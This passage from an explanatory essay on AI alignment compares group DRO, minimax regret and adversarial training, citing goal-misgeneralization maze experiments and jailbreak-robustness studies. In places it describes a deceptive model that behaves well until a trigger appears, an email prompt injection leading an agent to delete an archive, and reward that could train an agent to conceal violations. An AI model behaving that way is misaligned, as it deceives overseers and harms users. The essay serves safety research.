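The ranking therefore depends on which policies count as possible. Adding a policy R that scores 0.60 in H and 0 in N raises the best possible value in H to 0.60, even though nobody would release R. Q's highest regret becomes 0.52 and P's remains 0.50, so the criterion now selects P. The reversal matters only if policies cannot tell the groups apart, because a policy that could would be able to behave like R in H and like Q in N, and its highest regret would be 0.02.

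### Groups that cannot improve

A high loss can be a poor guide to where training should concentrate. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) groups patients by the combination of tests they received. Some combinations contain little information about the outcome, so even the best model for those patients has a high loss. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of such a group, which leaves less weight for groups on which the model could still improve.

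They instead minimize the worst group's excess loss, an objective that Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang studied in 2022:

minimize over θ: maximum over g of [ L_g(θ) − L_g* ]

Here L_g* is the lowest loss that the available kinds of model can achieve in group g. Subtracting it can change which group is worst, so it affects worst-group training. It would not affect average-case training, because it lowers the average by the same constant whatever the parameters are.

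Nobody knows L_g*, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by training separate models on each group and measuring their loss on patients held out from training. They choose the type of model on one set of patients and score it on another, since using the same patients for both would make the estimate too low. They then subtract a margin, which is larger for small groups, to make it less likely that the estimate is too high. An estimate that is too high would understate a group's excess loss and give the group too little weight.

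Their method reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% and excess loss by up to 95% compared with earlier methods. These best-case figures also reflect a second change, a shared internal representation that lets groups with different tests learn from one another. For an agent's high-permission sessions, the estimate of L_g* would be based on few examples, so the margin would be wide and the regret calculation rough.

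### Proxy goals that training does not detect

The most developed argument for regret in alignment concerns the kind of malign failure Christiano described, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how this can happen even when the training reward is correct. Its main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner earns almost as much reward as one that heads for the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which rewards nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior in some rarer situations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the proxy.

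The setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is one setup of the environment, such as a maze with particular walls and a particular cheese position. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it cannot discourage the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return. Let *a* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *b* their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when *a* is close to zero and *b* is close to one.

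Their first theorem concerns average-case training. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training, which is never perfect, finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If a is no larger than ε, training might find a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than b × C short of the best true return there.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels, which make up a share a of training, so its average return is at most a below the best. Suppose one training level in a thousand is distinguishing and the tolerance ε is 0.01. The policy loses at most 0.001 in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, it loses more than 0.72 there. The theorem shows that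 average-case training can accept such a policy. Whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily, which the theorem does not model.

The second theorem replaces the average with worst-case regret:

minimize over π: maximum over levels of [ best possible return − return of π ]

If a policy can observe which level it is in, it can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on each level, so its average return is at most ε below the best possible under any deployment distribution over the same levels. A policy that ignored the cheese would have high regret in levels where the cheese was away from the corner, however rare those levels were in training.

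Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every mix of levels has worst-case regret of at most ε, so protection against all such shifts requires low worst-case regret. If the search for the worst level is imperfect, the guarantee weakens by however much the search falls short of the maximum regret.

Both theorems use ε, but a given ε is much harder to reach for worst-case regret because the policy has to be nearly optimal on every level. Average-case training can also rule out the proxy if its average shortfall is small enough. If a fraction a of levels are distinguishing, an average shortfall of ε allows a mean shortfall of up to ε/a on those levels. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, guaranteeing a mean shortfall below 1% on those levels requires an average shortfall below 0.001%. The case for regret therefore depends on whether a training method can find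 and correct rare failures more efficiently than by making average performance almost perfect.

The guarantee is also weaker when the policy can't tell which level it is in. Suppose two levels look identical, but turning left earns a reward of 1 in one and turning right earns it in the other. Every policy then has regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. Since worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5, minimizing it doesn't require reducing a regret of 0.4 on another level, even if zero is achievable there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this gap to their bound. Following 2024 work by Michael Beukman and colleagues, they also suggest a refinement that keeps reducing regret on other levels after the worst case stops improving. Agents often face this problem. For example, a home directory and a temporary backup may look alike.

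### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simulated mazes:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the true goal is again the cheese and the proxy is a dish. Ordinary levels put both in the same place, and distinguishing levels separate them.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. A policy that has learned to value keys for themselves will waste time collecting more than it can use.

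They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and then tested the policies only on distinguishing levels. All the methods used the same network design and reinforcement-learning algorithm, so they differed only in how they chose levels.

The researchers compared two regret-based methods with the average-case method, domain randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the current policy's regret on each, keeps those with the highest estimates and trains the policy on levels from the store. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but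 they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the store.

Domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the policies still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy goal and badly on the true one. They had therefore learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

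The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned it when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum return for each level. It then learned the intended goal in all three environments at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. The methods succeeded by training on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels occurred in the underlying distribution.

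Longer average-case training only partly substituted for minimizing regret. At a share of 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, extra training had diminishing returns, and domain randomization was less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training run because they also played through levels solely to estimate regret.

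How the maze was encoded also mattered. In Cheese on a Dish, the input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When each position was encoded once, domain randomization was also fairly robust at low shares. With more copies of the dish's position, it became much less robust, while the regret-based methods performed about as well as before. Average-case training may therefore avoid a proxy goal simply because the true goal is as easy to detect, and a developer may not know whether it is.

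In the same experiments, the researchers also tested worst-case value by changing the level-selection methods to look for low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the store filled with mazes whose walls blocked the mouse from the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. A policy earns no reward in an unsolvable maze whatever it does, so it can't learn anything there. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary levels. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is also zero, so the regret is zero.

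### Errors in estimating regret

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL performed worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best possible return from experience. It estimated a policy's regret on a level as the highest return any attempt on that level had achieved, minus the current policy's average return. This works if training occasionally produces a good attempt by chance. With 10 keys and only 3 chests, good attempts were unlikely, so the estimates were too low.

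Suppose a policy hoards keys and opens one of three chests, and no earlier attempt on that level opened more than one. Its estimated regret is zero, but its true regret is about the reward from two chests. A level on which the policy makes a small, inconsistent mistake will get higher priority. ACCEL's edits appear to have worsened this problem by giving it more freedom to fill its store with levels whose regret was easy to overestimate relative to that of the important ones.

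This weakness is serious for alignment because the method is least reliable where a policy has always pursued the wrong goal. If an agent has never handled a certain dangerous session well, there is no record of a better outcome to compare with. The difficulty is not limited to the maze experiments. *TRACED* (2025) notes that the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments, so existing methods use substitutes for regret, such as the best return so far or the average amount by which outcomes exceed the system's own predictions during an episode.

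When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied the exact best return in Keys and Chests, ACCEL learned the right goal. They computed that return by checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect the keys and chests. A developer can't do a comparable calculation for an agent with access to a production server. The researchers suggest training a second policy to find out what return is achievable, or using a network's predictions of future reward, but either could miss the same things the first policy misses.

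### What the regret guarantee assumes

Unlike group DRO, minimizing worst-case regret does not require the developer to name the dangerous group, or even to know what the proxy goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that it does require the developer to be able to train in situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, once the search has found them, and that the reward must be correct in those situations.

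The first assumption is that the training distribution contains some distinguishing levels. When it contained none, the methods in the main experiments had nothing to amplify. A version of ACCEL did learn the right goal from such a distribution, because the researchers had given it edits that could create distinguishing levels by moving the cheese anywhere or swapping the numbers of keys and chests. For the agent, the equivalent would be a simulator that can produce realistic sessions with irreversible permissions. Searching for such sessions among possible text inputs is the task of adversarial training.

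A wrong reward in rare situations can make behavior worse, as a mistaken judge can in worst-group training. If hiding a rule violation earns a high reward, an honest agent has high regret, and training will push it toward concealment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in corner cases and propose that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in those cases.

They also argue that the approach should improve as AI does, because more capable systems will be better at finding or constructing rare situations with high regret. That improvement in search is plausible, but it would not correct errors in the reward. The experiments are also weak evidence about language models, because they used small networks trained from scratch in mazes where a program could check what the best policy would achieve.

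### Uncertainty about the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address a known weakness of using RLHF to train language models, which is that the reward can be wrong. The reward model learns human preferences from a limited set of comparisons. Past a certain point in the language model's training, the reward scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls.

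In distributionally robust regret optimization, the uncertainty set contains possible reward models instead of possible input distributions. Standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) would judge a policy by its score under the least favorable reward model in the set. The regret version measures how far the policy scores below the best policy under each reward model, and minimizes the largest gap.

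For a single prompt, let r_i be the learned reward of response i and π_i the probability that the model gives that response. An adversary may change the rewards by a total of at most δ. The worst-case regret is then

δ + maximum over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − (π₁r₁ + … + π_nr_n)

The adversary can achieve this maximum by using its whole budget on one response. If it raises the reward of response k by δ, a policy that always gave response k would gain δ. The current policy gives that response with probability π_k, so it gains only δπ_k, and the gap grows by δ(1 − π_k). The best target is the response with the largest r_k − δπ_k, which favors responses that the reward model already rates highly but the policy rarely gives. These are the responses the developer would most regret neglecting if the reward model had slightly underrated them.

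A small example shows how this differs from standard DRO. Three responses have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the adversary's budget is 0.5.

| Objective | Probabilities | Mean learned reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Standard DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

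Under standard DRO, the adversary lowers the reward of whichever response the policy gives most often, so the policy hedges by splitting its probability evenly between the best two responses. The regret objective also hedges, but it keeps more probability on the response that the reward model ranks first. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks responses correctly, even with inaccurate scores, the regret solution earns at least as much true reward as the DRO solution. This result does not apply if the ranking is wrong. Both methods also depend on the adversary's budget, δ. As δ grows, the regret solution approaches an equal chance of every possible response, so a language model would mostly produce nonsense.

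A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm works with a sample. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and scores each relative to the others. The new method adds a bonus to each sampled response's reward, proportional to the estimated probability that a softened version of the adversary would target that response. The budget grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

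Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters and evaluated it with a separate, larger reward model. The reward models used for training and evaluation agreed on 85.7% of response pairs. The figures below show each method's best improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, softened adversary and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
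| GRPO, unmodified | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Regret, bonus for a single sampled response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

GRPO had the higher training reward but the lower held-out reward, the pattern the method is meant to reduce. The comparison with standard DRO is the strongest evidence for using regret, because both methods had the same information about the budget and moved about equally far from the starting model. The advantage over GRPO is less certain. The version that gave its bonus to a single response did worse than GRPO, so the result depends on the details of the algorithm. The researchers also used the evaluation model to set the initial budget and tune other settings, which may have favored their method. The held-out score indicates better protection against errors in the reward model, but it is an average over ordinary prompts, so it provides little evidence about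 severe failures on rare inputs.

### A different regret in post-training

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, use the word "regret" for something else. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant, and it usually combines several sources of data, such as mathematics and instruction-following. Their measure compares a training run with the best result that group DRO could have achieved:

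R = sum over steps t of [ highest source loss at step t − lowest achievable highest source loss ]

This objective subtracts the same benchmark at every step, whichever source is worst at the time. It still targets the source with the highest loss, so it would choose P over Q in the example with groups H and N. It adds a way to follow the worst source as it changes. In the experiments, the worst source changed on average 41 times per 1,000 steps when models learned from example answers, 31 times when they learned from preferences between responses, and 20 times in reinforcement learning.

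These changes are hard to track because each step measures the loss on only one source, and the other estimates go out of date as the model learns. The algorithm keeps a running average of each source's loss, weighted toward recent measurements. It adds an allowance for uncertainty that grows while a source goes unsampled, then trains on the source with the highest total. For convex losses, the regret over T steps with K sources grows roughly in proportion to K^(1/4) × T^(3/4). Regret per step therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. Zang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same limited measurements can do much better in the worst case.

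The six main comparisons tested the method on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives final accuracy in percent, first on the worst source or test and then on average.

| Training and model | Worst, uniform sampling | Worst, new method | Average, uniform sampling | Average, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 28.52 | 39.36 | 37.89 |
| Example answers, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07 | 24.22 | 25.98 | 25.29 |
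| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76 | 79.33 | 80.53 | 81.59 |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.79 | 77.42 | 81.06 | 81.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 21.81 | 28.98 | 28.74 |
| Reinforcement learning on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 84.88 | 84.08 | 87.74 |

Worst-source accuracy rose in all six cases, by 1.4 to 7.0 percentage points, but average accuracy fell in three. Three runs of preference training on Qwen2.5-3B gave a mean gain of 2.57 points, with a spread of 1.04. The method added almost no time per step. But the sources test ordinary skills, so the results are evidence about uneven competence more than about rare dangers, and the source with the lowest score may be the hardest subject rather than the most neglected one.

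One method in the preference experiments, AutoMixAlign (Corrado et al., 2025), does measure sources against what is achievable. It trains a specialist model on each source and directs training according to how far the general model falls short of the specialists. Its better version reached a worst-source accuracy of 80.25% on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 79.33% for the method of Zang and colleagues. On Llama3.2-3B, the figures were 77.37% and 77.42%, respectively. The two methods also differ in other ways, but in these tests measuring against the achievable loss brought little or no gain in worst-source accuracy and required training three additional models.

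## The case for searching for the worst input

Suppose the hypothetical agent starts reading its users' email after release, and an attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to delete an archive. The training data contain no sessions like this, so reweighting cannot help. Model Y could fail in 95% of these sessions and still have a group DRO score of 0.02.

Advocates of adversarial training conclude that developers have to find or construct such inputs before anyone else does. A person, a program or another AI model acts as the adversary and looks for an input that makes the model fail. A judge confirms the failure, the developer adds the input to the training data with a better response, and the adversary attacks the retrained model. The regret-based maze methods also searched, but they looked for mazes with high regret, and only among those that their generator and edits could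 produce.

### From reweighting to reachable inputs

Adversarial training is a form of DRO with a much larger uncertainty set. Let A be the set of inputs the adversary can reach, and let U contain every distribution over A. As with group DRO, the worst mixture consists entirely of its worst member, which is now a single input, so the objective becomes

minimize over θ: maximum over x in A of loss(θ, x)

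Unlike a reweighted dataset, A can include inputs that nobody has ever recorded.

*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that sets of distributions based on divergences, such as the chi-squared divergence, give positive probability only to cases already in the data. A survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), shows that this holds for the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences but not for every divergence.

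The Wasserstein distance avoids the restriction because it measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The set can then include distributions that put probability on inputs close to the training data but not in it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the training distribution. With a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two possible inputs, the set contains, for every possible input, a distribution that puts all its probability on that input, and DRO becomes a search for the worst input.

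Adversarial training for image classifiers usually lies between these extremes. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, treat it as the special case in which each training image x_i may move by at most δ:

minimize over θ: average over i of [ maximum over x′ within δ of x_i of loss(θ, x′) ]

Another version limits only the root-mean-square distance across all the images to δ, so with 100 images the adversary could leave 99 unchanged and move one by 10δ.

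Because the formula still averages over training examples, it gives little weight to failures near rare ones. The pure maximum avoids this problem but measures progress crudely. If the loss is 1 for any failure and 0 otherwise, a model with one bad input in A gets the same score as a model with a million. Text adds another difficulty, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewording it completely can preserve the meaning. Adversaries for language models therefore usually search over whole prompts or over the model's internal state.

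### Christiano's three routes

In 2018, Christiano argued that powerful systems must never fail too badly on any input. He described three existing ways to pursue that goal and expected them to work better together than alone.

Adversarial training was the first. Its basic problem is that some failures may remain however hard the adversary looks. Christiano gave the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 20th would take about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years, so searching ten times as long would find only three or four more failures. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so he thought it would inevitably produce kinds of failure that the adversary could not.

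Verification would replace the search with a proof that no input leads to bad behavior. Such proofs are difficult for large networks, though developers could train a network to be easier to verify. Christiano was more worried about the specification, because a proof needs a precise statement of what counts as bad. He suggested, among other options, using a slow, trusted model of the human overseer as the specification and proving that the fast model never does anything the slow model would reject. Developers would still need a model of the overseer they could trust.

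The third route, transparency, means examining a model's internal workings to predict when it would fail. Christiano hoped this would work for malign failures because, unlike benign ones, they take competence, and training builds competence only in parts of the network that do something during training. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore be active on ordinary training data, where researchers can study it. But if developers retrain the model each time they find a problem, they may remove the problems they can understand and leave the ones they cannot. Christiano advised developers without great faith in their tools to treat even one catastrophic finding as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

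In the discussion of the essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the adversary has to find every way the system could fail, because a single overlooked failure could be catastrophic. He thought an adversary with enough information might manage this, but he doubted that developers could know it had, since they would need a strong argument that no other failures remained. He also expected verification to be very resource-intensive and thought transparency would add safety without guaranteeing it. Christiano replied that verification might take few additional resources if the property was easy to satisfy and the task itself was hard.

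Shah's objection counts against claiming that a search assures safety, but not against using search to remove failures. A model with fewer dangerous inputs is safer even if nobody can prove that the search found them all.

### Describing a situation that nobody can produce

There are some dangerous inputs that no adversary can write. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes an example from Christiano in which a deceptive model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but the adversary cannot find the right factors. If someone publishes them after the model's release, the model will start to misbehave.

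Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe such a situation without producing it. The description might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, typically people assisted by a copy of the model, then estimates two probabilities, and their product is the training penalty:

penalty = P(a deployment input fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits)

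If the overseer puts these at 1% and 90%, the penalty is 0.9%. "Unacceptable" here excludes honest mistakes, much as Christiano's category of malign failures does.

Christiano set two conditions for a workable scheme. A good model must be able to behave acceptably under every permitted description, and the adversary must be able to find a description that exposes a bad model, if one exists. "An input that makes the model want to kill everyone" breaks the first condition because it assumes the failure it is supposed to test for. The first probability in the formula handles this case, because almost no deployment input would fit that description if the model were good. The formula also gives unlikely situations less weight, so it is not a pure worst-case measure.

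The overseer cannot run the model on an input that does not exist, so the second probability has to come from inspecting the model. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) thought checks on a finished model could plausibly reveal a proxy goal but were unlikely to catch a model actively trying to deceive its examiners. He concluded that the checks probably have to be part of training, so that deception never develops. Without such checks, adversarial training can remove every failure the adversary produces and still leave a hidden trigger in place.

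### An early test with human adversaries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the approach using a deliberately simple definition of catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a separate classifier had to reject any proposal that introduced a physical injury to a character. A catastrophe was an injury that the classifier let through.

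The researchers, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets from fan fiction. They then trained new versions on examples from three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, trying to get injuries past the classifier.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 snippets.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

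Successful attacks became harder to find. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to beat the original classifier and 26 minutes to beat the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that adversarial training mostly left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones.

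Performance on ordinary stories did not change. In a random sample of 100,033 snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. The team had set a strict cutoff, rejecting any snippet with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, and this improved reliability more than the adversarial training. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

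The team later said that its first public account had been too positive. With an ordinary 50% cutoff, the final classifier let through more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, about two-thirds of which contained injuries. One researcher took around 40 minutes to write a snippet in which a character dies violently. The classifier scored it at 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict cutoff. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable on other inputs.

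Two features of the design help explain this. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier trained on few of the severe ones that mattered most. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Many misses occurred simply because a small model didn't understand the text, so the project provides little evidence about models that understand a harmful action and take it anyway.

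### Tests on newer language models

Recent work mostly concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with requests it should refuse. Many researchers now use latent adversarial training, in which an adversary changes the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) rather than the prompt, and the model learns to refuse despite the change. Activations vary continuously, so a program can calculate which change does the most damage instead of trying one wording after another. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) presents a targeted version, in which the adversary pushes the model toward a particular harmful response.

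Models trained in these ways still fail on simple attacks. They may resist an elaborate string of symbols but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error. The adversary may miss the worst variation on a training prompt, or the training prompts may not cover the ways people phrase harmful requests. They argue that earlier methods dealt with the first and neglected the second.

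To improve coverage, they started from harmful responses and worked backward. A diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, so they gave it a harmful response and had it generate prompts that could have produced it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model. They then trained on the resulting 1,600 prompts while applying worst-case changes to each prompt's numerical representation.

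They then tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviors with five attacks, one of which used the same diffusion technique as the training data. The table gives the percentage of behaviors that each attack elicited from Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Adversarial training | Diffusion attack | Most successful other attack | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Worst-case changes to fixed prompts | 88 | 13 | 88 |
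| Targeted latent training | 94 | 15 | 94 |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 23 | 88 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts and worst-case changes | 32 | 8 | 36 |

Each half of the method made up for a weakness in the other. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method cut the final figure to 18%, compared with 75% and 93% for the two earlier methods tested. But nearly all of this advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which the training data had prepared the model for. Against the other four attacks, the combined method did no better than the best earlier method on either model. The results are therefore good evidence that wider coverage protects against the inputs it covers, but weaker evidence that it protects against new kinds of attack.

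Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts. If the loss is at most M and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average of ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of its value on real prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.02. A generator could omit a kind of prompt that makes up one in ten thousand real prompts and barely change that margin, so the bound offers little protection for very rare inputs.

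Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, provide a better test of transfer, because their training used no jailbreak prompts from the attacks in the test. They argue that earlier latent methods train on one kind of harmful response, but real jailbreaks may make a model comply directly, play a role or hide the answer in computer code. Their adversary therefore searches for many changes at once. It adds each of several vectors to the activations in an early layer and measures the average shift each causes in a deeper layer. It then adjusts the vectors to maximize the nuclear norm of the table of shifts, which grows when the shifts are large and when they point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

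The test used seven attacks on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table below gives harmfulness scores, where lower is better. It lists CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, separately from the mean of the other six.

| Model | Attack | Original model | Targeted latent training | Diffusion prompts and worst-case changes | Varied latent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
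| Qwen2.5-7B | Other six | 30.5 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Other six | 14.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Other six | 55.0 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.9 |

The earlier methods transferred well to most attacks, including translation into other languages, but barely affected the code-based attack. Varied changes cut that attack's score by about two-thirds. In a further experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar vectors worked as well as training on all 512, while training on a single targeted vector worked much worse. This supports the claim that variety made the difference. The trained models also refused harmless requests more often.

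These results are encouraging, but the models are small by current standards and the failures are easy to recognize, since the correct response is always to refuse. An agent in a high-permission session, by contrast, has to carry out some deletions and not others. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that adding vectors explores only simple changes close to the model's normal activations. They may train on some activations that no prompt could produce, and their adversary may never try some of the activations that dangerous prompts cause.

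### When search beats group weights

Searching for the worst input has its clearest advantage where there are real attackers. An attacker can send malicious emails every day, even if they are rare in ordinary traffic, so their frequency in past data is a poor guide to the risk. If the developer can write similar emails and recognize a bad response, adversarial training can reduce that risk, but no choice of group weights would.

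Search has less of an advantage when the developer already has many examples of the dangerous situation. For ordinary high-permission sessions, group weights focus training on cases that real users produce, while an adversary may focus on bizarre requests that no user would make. Search also helps less with bad outputs that occur once in a million responses to a common request, because the input is already in the data and an adversary that tries it a few times will almost certainly see only good responses.

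The judge's errors can do even more harm here than in worst-group training, because an adversary that searches for high loss will seek out harmless responses that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. If the judge cannot recognize a kind of harm, the adversary is not rewarded for finding it, so the search is not directed toward similar cases.

### What a failed search shows

A search can find no failures because the model is safe or because the adversary is weak. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trained an attacking and a defending language model together, gives an example of the second. When neither model had prior training in its role, almost every attack soon failed, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. This left the defender with little to learn from. Training against an attacker with 14 billion parameters produced a safer defender than training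 against an attacker with 7 billion.

The adversary also has to adapt to the model being tested. A model may resist every attack in a fixed collection because it has learned to recognize those attacks, as Redwood suspected of its classifier. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defenses against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, using adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones.

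Even a strong adaptive search does not measure a model's failure rate, because the adversary's inputs are not a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calculates the risk that remains after random testing, assuming that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. If every failure rate is equally likely before testing, then after n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in m later uses is m/(n + m + 1). Reducing that chance to 1% for one day of the agent's million sessions would take about 99 million tests without a failure. The formula does not apply to n failed attacks, which could be much more or much less informative than n random tests. Researchers have proposed low-probability estimation, a generalization of adversarial training, to estimate the chance of failures that no search has found.

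A failed search measures how much effort it takes to make the model fail. If skilled people spend a month trying to plant instructions in the agent's email and never succeed, an outsider with similar skills and resources probably won't succeed quickly either. But that month of testing reveals very little about whether the model would fail if its input contained the factors of RSA-2048, because the testers have no practical way to find those factors.

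## The case for keeping the average objective and improving the data

Suppose the agent's developer builds a simulator of high-permission sessions and adds its output to the training data until such sessions make up 5% of the total. If the rest are routine, Model X's average loss on the new data is about 0.035 and Model Y's is about 0.012. Average-case training now favors Y without any change to the objective.

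Advocates of keeping the average objective argue that a worst-case objective does little more than set the mixture of training data, which a developer can also set directly. They would instead work on collecting better data and understanding what a model learns from it.

### A mixture for every worst-case solution

The mathematical support comes from Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*. They consider a finite list of groups whose expected losses L₁(θ), …, L_m(θ) are differentiable. Let θ* be a local minimum of the worst-group loss, so that no small change in the parameters lowers it. They prove that there are shares q₁, …, q_m, nonnegative and adding up to 1, for which

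q₁∇L₁(θ*) + … + q_m∇L_m(θ*) = 0

This makes θ* a stationary point of the average loss on that mixture of groups. The gradient there is zero, so ordinary training that started at θ* would stay there.

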